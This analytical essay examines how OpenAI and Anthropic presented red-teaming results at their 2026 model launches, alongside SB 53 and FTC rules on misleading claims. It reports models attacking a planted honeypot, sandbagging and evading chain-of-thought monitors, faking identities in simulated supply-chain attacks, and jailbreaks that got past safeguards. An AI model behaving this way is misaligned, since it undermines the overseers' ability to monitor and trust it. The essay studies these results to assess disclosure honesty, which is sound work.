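Both statements are claims of assurance that red teaming partly supports, though neither quite amounts to "safe to release". The first is qualified by "we believe" and names the standard the company applied, and OpenAI admits in the card that its monitoring may miss misbehaviour or act too late. The card is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and then the leaders' decision. It describes the disasters OpenAI wants to prevent, such as self-spreading attacks on widely used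 software, along with the safeguards and the tests. OpenAI has withheld the rest of the report, partly because some of it would help attackers. That is a legitimate reason, but it means outsiders have to take the final judgment on trust, even though they can read much of the evidence.

Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI slowed Astra's launch to add safety tests once it suspected that the model might reach the Critical level. A company that only wanted to look careful would have had less reason to accept a delay.

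### How a zero lost its caveats

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model would do something similar again. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model proves it has broken into a target by retrieving a hidden code. OpenAI then planted a second code as bait, or a honeypot, in the software that runs the exercise. A well-behaved model should leave this second code alone, however many times it has failed at the real problem.

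According to OpenAI's system card, Sol made a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4 per cent of cases and Astra in none. The card warns that these figures do not describe normal use, because OpenAI ran the test without its cyber safeguards. It adds that the test involved only two planted services and unusually difficult problems, and "provides limited evidence about other tasks". Astra's result doesn't show that it would respect every limit on what it may do. According to the card's change log, OpenAI expanded its account of these limitations on 9 September, so people who read the card only at launch saw a less complete version.

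OpenAI reports the result near the top of its announcement as 48 per cent for Sol and 0 per cent for Astra. It mentions that Sol ran without production safeguards and that the tasks were difficult or impossible, but the main text omits the card's warning against inferring general trust from a zero on a narrow test. OpenAI invites that inference just before the figures, where it tells customers that they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

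Executives and reporters discussing the launch often left out the test and gave only the conclusion. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling Astra the company's "most aligned model ever" in an interview after the launch. An aligned model is, roughly, one that does what its developers and users intend. Like OpenAI's announcement, the headline of Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* compares Astra with all models, not just OpenAI's.

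| Source | What it reports | Qualifications that remain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two days before launch | Sol tried to reach the bait in 56 per cent of tests, Astra in none | Safeguards were off, and this was not normal use |
| OpenAI, system card | 55.4 per cent and none | All of the above, and a zero is limited evidence about other tasks |
| OpenAI, announcement | 48 per cent and 0 per cent | Sol ran without safeguards, on difficult or impossible tasks |
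| Altman on Fox Business | "Most aligned model ever" | The comparison is with OpenAI's own models |
| Engadget, headline | The most aligned model in the world | The claim is OpenAI's |

The three figures for Sol may differ because they count different things. When OpenAI ran an updated version of the test later in September, Sol tried to exploit the bait in 59.6 per cent of cases and succeeded in 53.0 per cent. If the 48 per cent also counts successes, the announcement would understate the result by reporting a lower number than it could have. Still, the texts should make clear what each figure counts.

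The announcement also left out results that point the other way. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the system card describes independent tests in which Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that many other programs depend on. Socket is a security company with an interest in the subject, but AISI reached a similar conclusion on 28 September, when it reported that Astra carries out unsanctioned activity of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. These findings don't refute the honeypot result, but they show why the card was right to call that result limited and why the announcement needed the same warning.

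*GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the comparison with the rest of the world, asking what OpenAI means by "aligned" and why the company thinks Astra is more aligned than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The announcement partly answers this by reporting that, in OpenAI's own test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra caused bad outcomes in 2.4 per cent of cases and Fable 5.1 in 9.5 per cent. But it gives no scores for rival models on the honeypot test or the other alignment tests in the same table.

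### A caveat that survived

OpenAI treated another unfavorable result differently. Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, its monitors didn't detect it, and Astra could also sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI included this in the *Safety overview*, among the seven most important things to know about the launch. The announcement also has a paragraph on the decline in monitorability, but it leaves out the result about deliberately poor performance.

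eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* called the safety disclosures more consequential than the model's improvements. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) goes on to say that the model "admits it is better at hiding". This also drops a qualification, but to OpenAI's disadvantage, since most of the evidence came from tests in which people had instructed the model to hide. Other reporters took the disclosures mainly as reassurance. The headline of Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* implies that safeguards have solved the problem, and Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* says that OpenAI calls the model its "safest", although the announcement used the word "aligned".

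One paragraph appears in both the *Safety overview* and the system card, but the overview's version lacks a smaller qualification. Both versions report that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The card also mentions the limits that come from evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it is in a test. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 8.83 per cent of the simulated tasks that OpenAI used for a later comparison, and Sol's in 2.56 per cent, so Astra may have behaved better partly because it recognised the test. Perhaps the overview lacks the qualification because OpenAI revised only the card after launch.

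### The reply that announcements must be short

A developer can reply that nobody would read an announcement containing every caveat, and that anyone who wants the detail can open the system card. This reply has some merit, because OpenAI links to the card several times in the announcement, and few companies in other industries tell the public as much about the faults of a new product.

Lack of space doesn't explain the missing warning about the honeypot test. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI told readers in fifteen words that the figures described test conditions and not normal use. The announcement includes footnotes on the gaps between prime numbers and covers the decline in monitorability, which takes more explaining than the warning would.

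A caveat that appears only in a system card is enough for researchers and regulators, who will read it, but not for a customer deciding whether to let Astra handle payments. The launch claim itself should include a qualification if omitting it would change what a reasonable reader does. The number of GPU-hours can stay in the card because no customer will act on it, but a warning against relying on a result should appear next to any claim that would lead people to rely on that result.

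### Does premise 4 hold?

OpenAI's texts on Astra are consistent with premise 4 if the premise means that nobody presents red teaming as proof that a model is safe. OpenAI did not certify Astra on the basis of its red teaming. The company says that jailbreaks probably remain, that its monitors can fail and that a zero on one test is limited evidence.

But the discovery defence fails if developers use red teaming as assurance of any kind, and OpenAI does. Its leaders drew on a report about the safeguards and their tests when they judged those safeguards sufficient, and the company tells the public that jailbreak testing is part of how it knows Astra is more robust. Google uses its evaluations similarly in its sentence about Gemini 3. So critics do not misunderstand the purpose of the testing when they ask whether it was good enough for these uses.

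The premise holds better for some speakers than for others. The system card usually stated how far each result went. The announcement cited some of the same results in advising readers to trust the model, and the chief executive summarized them with a superlative. OpenAI published the system card and the announcement on the same day under its own name, so journalists aren't responsible for the difference between them. But OpenAI made both claims at once, to different audiences, so this is not the clearest form of switching standards.

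One company's launch cannot show how common this is. Astra was unusual because OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and had more reason than most developers to publish its doubts.

### What the law adds

Two American laws are relevant to these claims. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids larger developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

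The law defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and only if a model contributed in certain ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's statement that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm is probably the sort of claim the law is meant to cover. A misleading claim that a chatbot resists insults would fall outside it. "Our most aligned model" is somewhere in between, and the exemption for reasonable statements would make it hard to challenge.

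SB 53 also strengthens the reply that the detail is published. It requires large developers, when they release a new frontier model, to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and to say how much outside evaluators were involved.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a consumer-protection law, prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's 1984 policy on substantiating advertisements, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement states or implies that the company has a particular kind of support, such as tests, the company must have at least that level of support. A developer that claimed "extensive red teaming shows our chatbot is safe" would therefore need tests capable of showing that the chatbot is safe, and a list of faults that testers found and engineers fixed would not be enough.

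In its 1983 statement on deception, the commission warned that accurate information in the body of a text may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A caveat in a system card may be even less likely to correct a misleading launch announcement, because it is in a separate document. However, the commission does not usually pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers wouldn't take seriously, so a company could argue that "the world's most aligned model" is just a boast, like "the world's best coffee". That argument is weaker when test scores appear a few lines below the claim.

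The two laws could penalize a developer for claiming more than its tests can support, which gives its lawyers a reason to read the system card before the announcement goes out. Neither law requires the developer to red-team its models well.

### Rewriting one claim

OpenAI's announcement introduces Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Leaving intelligence aside, the only comparison with rivals in its table of alignment results is the test of computer tasks. A sentence that kept to that test might read:

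*In our own test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, and without some of the protections that customers normally have, GPT-6 Astra caused harmful or unauthorised outcomes in 2.4 per cent of cases, compared with 9.5 to 22 per cent for the four other models we tested.*

This is still good news for OpenAI, and a customer can learn more from it. She can see that the company ran the test itself and that Astra sometimes failed. She can also ask which four models Astra was compared with, and would learn that one was OpenAI's own Sol and three were Anthropic's, with none from Google.

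## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: launch claims and what testers found

Outsiders can also judge a launch claim by what happens after the launch. Two models released in the summer of 2026, shortly before Astra, are useful examples because their developers reported opposite results. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it said testers had found no universal jailbreak. Three days later, it withdrew the model after the US government restricted access to it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, it disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

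### What Anthropic claimed on 9 June

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which lacks the usual protections against cyber misuse, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

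A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give any customer something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's protections removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough to release such a model to the public.

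Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Outside red teams had also failed to find one on long tasks "so far", although AISI had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic added that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could stop them before attackers used them at scale.

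This is a null result for a stated amount of testing, and the evidence supported it as worded. But if universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate per hour of testing, 1,000 hours without one only puts an upper bound on that rate of about one per 333 hours, by the rule of three. In Anthropic's public demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, participants found one in roughly 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,000 hours would produce none about three-quarters of the time, so the bounty result would be unsurprising even if Fable 5 were no harder to break than the earlier system.

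AISI's partial success was more informative. Skilled testers made some progress in a short time, which is a reason to think a longer search might have succeeded.

Anthropic also had evidence from an outside partner, which sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. This is good evidence about people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but little evidence about attackers who adapt over a long conversation. To test adaptive attacks, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could restart whenever the safeguards blocked it. Most of the tasks were simple. On more realistic ones, the company reported that it had "not yet seen successful jailbreaks on our production system".

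Anthropic also made an unqualified safety claim in the announcement, introducing Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use". It wrote that its classifiers prevented the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but noted only in a caption that nobody had tried to evade the safeguards in those tests.

At least one version of the central claim appeared without its caveat on launch day. The technology news site ITPro quoted Anthropic as saying that external red teams "also failed to find universal jailbreaks", and the passage did not mention AISI's progress. It is unclear where Anthropic used this shorter wording.

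### A jailbreaker's claim

Within days, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have broken Fable 5. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* identifies the person by the pseudonym Pliny.

Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5. Opus 4.8 may have written them, since it takes over when a classifier detects a forbidden subject. Anthropic said the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards. Anthropic also explained that the classifiers are separate from the model, so someone who overcomes the model's own refusals has not disabled the classifiers.

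The public evidence does not show who was right. Anthropic could check its own logs, but it also had a stake in the answer. The two sides disagreed about which model had written the replies and whether a reply containing only public information is a failure. These questions were more basic than the definition of "universal", which mattered little here.

### The suspension

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. The directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* (2026) attributes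 the controls to the Department of Commerce.

The text of the directive does not appear to be public, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Most public information about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic, which the directive restricted. VPNCentral treats the directive as the next stage of the dispute over Pliny's claim, but Anthropic traces it to a different finding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. It is unclear how the report reached the government.

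Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to use a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later added test results to this argument. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If those results are right, this jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself, though it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

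In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic also wrote that "no testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak". It named AISI among the testers but left out AISI's progress towards one, which Anthropic had reported in its launch announcement three days earlier. Quartz (2026) then reported that the US government, AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours on red teaming and that none had found a universal jailbreak. This matched Anthropic's account, but the article did not mention that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

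### What Anthropic said on its return

On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the period down.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The Decoder reports that the classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks. It also invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks.

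Accounts differ on what the repair achieved. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* (2026) describes the restrictions as a response to a cybersecurity jailbreak that Anthropic has now addressed. Anthropic agrees that it fixed the jailbreak but maintains that the jailbreak was never dangerous. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That makes the department's decision harder to understand, but a statement from the researchers themselves would be better evidence than Anthropic's summary.

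The technique in the Amazon report drew out only a narrow kind of help, so the report was consistent with the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But it showed that the safeguards wouldn't hold against everyone. Anthropic had warned of this, though the phrase "safe for general use" could easily give the opposite impression.

Anthropic's description of the finding as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is more doubtful. In a follow-up post, Anthropic classed finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find as low-risk and developing exploits as high-risk, and said it expects its classifiers to block high-risk work. Code that shows how to exploit a flaw looks like exploit development, even if weaker models can write it. The vulnerability finding was probably as harmless as Anthropic said. In September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, to look for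 vulnerabilities in source code.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's central claim about Sol, made in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), is that the safeguards it built for the launch are its "most robust yet". This is narrower than claiming that Sol is its safest model. OpenAI also wrote that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm under its own framework, which is a claim of assurance.

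The evidence for "most robust" concerned the filters more than the model. With the product's other safeguards switched off, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. On severe biology prompts, 94.3 per cent of its replies were safe, compared with 95.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. Any large improvement therefore had to come from the surrounding system. OpenAI had added classifiers that monitor patterns inside the model as it writes and can pause an answer for a further check. It reported that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This shows that the filters were stricter, but it doesn't measure how well they would withstand attempts to get around them.

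OpenAI tested this more directly with an automated search that used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks. It then measured the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks that require a model to reproduce known software vulnerabilities.

| Condition | Share of CyberGym tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6 per cent |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0 per cent |
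| Jailbreak against the safeguards, before further repairs | 10.0 per cent |
| The same jailbreak, after further repairs | 0 per cent |

The second row shows that the jailbreak left Sol's ability almost intact, so the low figures below it reflect the safeguards rather than a loss of ability. The zero is good evidence that OpenAI had repaired this weakness, but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks that the search had not found.

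Four private firms also attacked the system for over a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch.

AISI's results were worse. In every round up to the launch, its testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbroken model also appeared to perform as well on public tests of offensive hacking as it had before.

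OpenAI wrote that it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that AISI reported. This is weaker than its statement about the private firms, because it doesn't show that every fix worked. In the card's next sentence, OpenAI wrote that "UK AISI expects further red teaming to surface similar jailbreaks".

### OpenAI's defence of the release

OpenAI stresses that AISI's testers had advantages no real attacker would have. They could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations and the exact wording of its rules, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI gave them this access so they would find weak points faster, which is sensible when the goal is discovery.

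It is less useful for judging how long the safeguards would delay a criminal. Without the extra access, a search that took AISI hours might take days or months. OpenAI could estimate the difference by having equally skilled testers attack the ordinary product, but the card gives no such comparison.

OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its other protections, including monitoring across conversations and account bans, can stop an attacker who gets past one barrier. It says too that Sol is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at using them in real attacks, so broad access helps defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. These arguments are reasonable grounds for releasing a model with known weaknesses, but each needs its own evidence. For example, a jailbreak test that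 ends when the model completes a hacking task doesn't show whether OpenAI would have banned the account in time.

AISI's findings are consistent with the claim "our most robust yet", since experts can break even the strongest system a company has built within hours. The Decoder reported that AISI had already found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. In February 2026, AISI also published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. People who followed this work would have expected Sol to fail too, but a customer who read only "most robust" might not have.

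OpenAI's later comparison of Sol with Astra doesn't help to test the claim, because it left out the product's filters.

### How much depended on the word "universal"

The two companies used different definitions, and Anthropic changed its wording during the dispute:

| Source | What makes a jailbreak universal |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 9 June | It lets a user deal with the model as if the safeguards weren't there |
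| Anthropic, 12 June | It very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities |
| Anthropic, 30 June | It unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours |
| OpenAI, 9 July | It works on many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each one |

Anthropic's changes to the definition made its claim slightly easier to refute, because a technique that unlocked hacking but not biology might meet the later definitions but not the one of 9 June.

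The Amazon technique, as Anthropic describes it, would not count as universal under any of the four definitions, so the argument over the suspension was mainly about whether a narrower jailbreak could justify a recall. The definition caused no public dispute for Sol, because OpenAI itself called AISI's jailbreaks universal.

The reported results don't show that Fable 5 was harder to break than Sol. AISI's partial progress on Fable 5 might have counted as a universal jailbreak under OpenAI's looser definition, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe that progress in enough detail to tell. AISI also had several rounds with Sol and only a brief first look at Fable 5.

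Anthropic has since proposed replacing the yes-or-no label with a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft grades a cyber jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other criteria. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The finding would have been severe then, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could detect the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

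A scale like this would let a company and a government disagree about specific grades instead of a single word. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the technique would probably score 0. But the scale measures harm, and a jailbreak with no harmful result can still reveal a weakness in the safeguards. Someone would have to check whether variations of the technique could get more dangerous help from the model. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but doesn't say how far anyone tried to extend it.

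### Which release left the public better informed?

OpenAI gave careful readers more useful information than Anthropic did. Its account of AISI's work showed that experts with special access had repeatedly broken Sol's safeguards, roughly how long this took, and that the testers expected to do it again. Anthropic's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is harder to interpret. The clause about AISI was the most useful part of Anthropic's claim for predicting what would happen next.

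But OpenAI put its most important finding, AISI's jailbreaks, too far down in its system card. The card opens with the six most important things to know. The fifth, in both the launch-day and later versions, is that the testing was more intensive than for any earlier release. It includes the number of GPU-hours but not the jailbreaks. Anthropic had put AISI's progress in its announcement, beside the null result. Someone who read only the opening summary of OpenAI's card would have learned less about Sol's weaknesses than someone who read Anthropic's announcement learned about Fable 5's.

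OpenAI could reply that it had already worked to repair the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more, which weakens that reason for leaving them out of the summary. Anthropic could fairly reply that it can't disclose a universal jailbreak nobody has found, and that a developer with stronger safeguards will have fewer failures to report. But that doesn't explain why it dropped AISI's progress from its 12 June statement.

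AISI's list of red-team posts up to 23 November 2026 includes no report on jailbreaking either model, so the public knows both results mainly from the companies whose products AISI tested. An account from AISI that included how much time and access its testers had in each case would have been more useful than either company's summary.

Disclosure had a downside for OpenAI. In *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit Vulnerabilities*, Callahan used AISI's findings to argue that the safeguards "keep breaking" and that OpenAI had released the model anyway. The US government also limited early access to GPT-5.6, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but OpenAI released it publicly eight days after Fable 5 returned.

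GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale despite reports of universal jailbreaks, while Fable 5, which had a reported narrow jailbreak, went offline. Officials may have had good reasons for treating them differently. OpenAI had worked on repairs before the public release, and a jailbreak of Fable 5 could have exposed what Anthropic calls the strongest cyber capabilities of any model. But unless the government publishes its reasons, other developers can't tell which kinds of failure would lead it to suspend a model.
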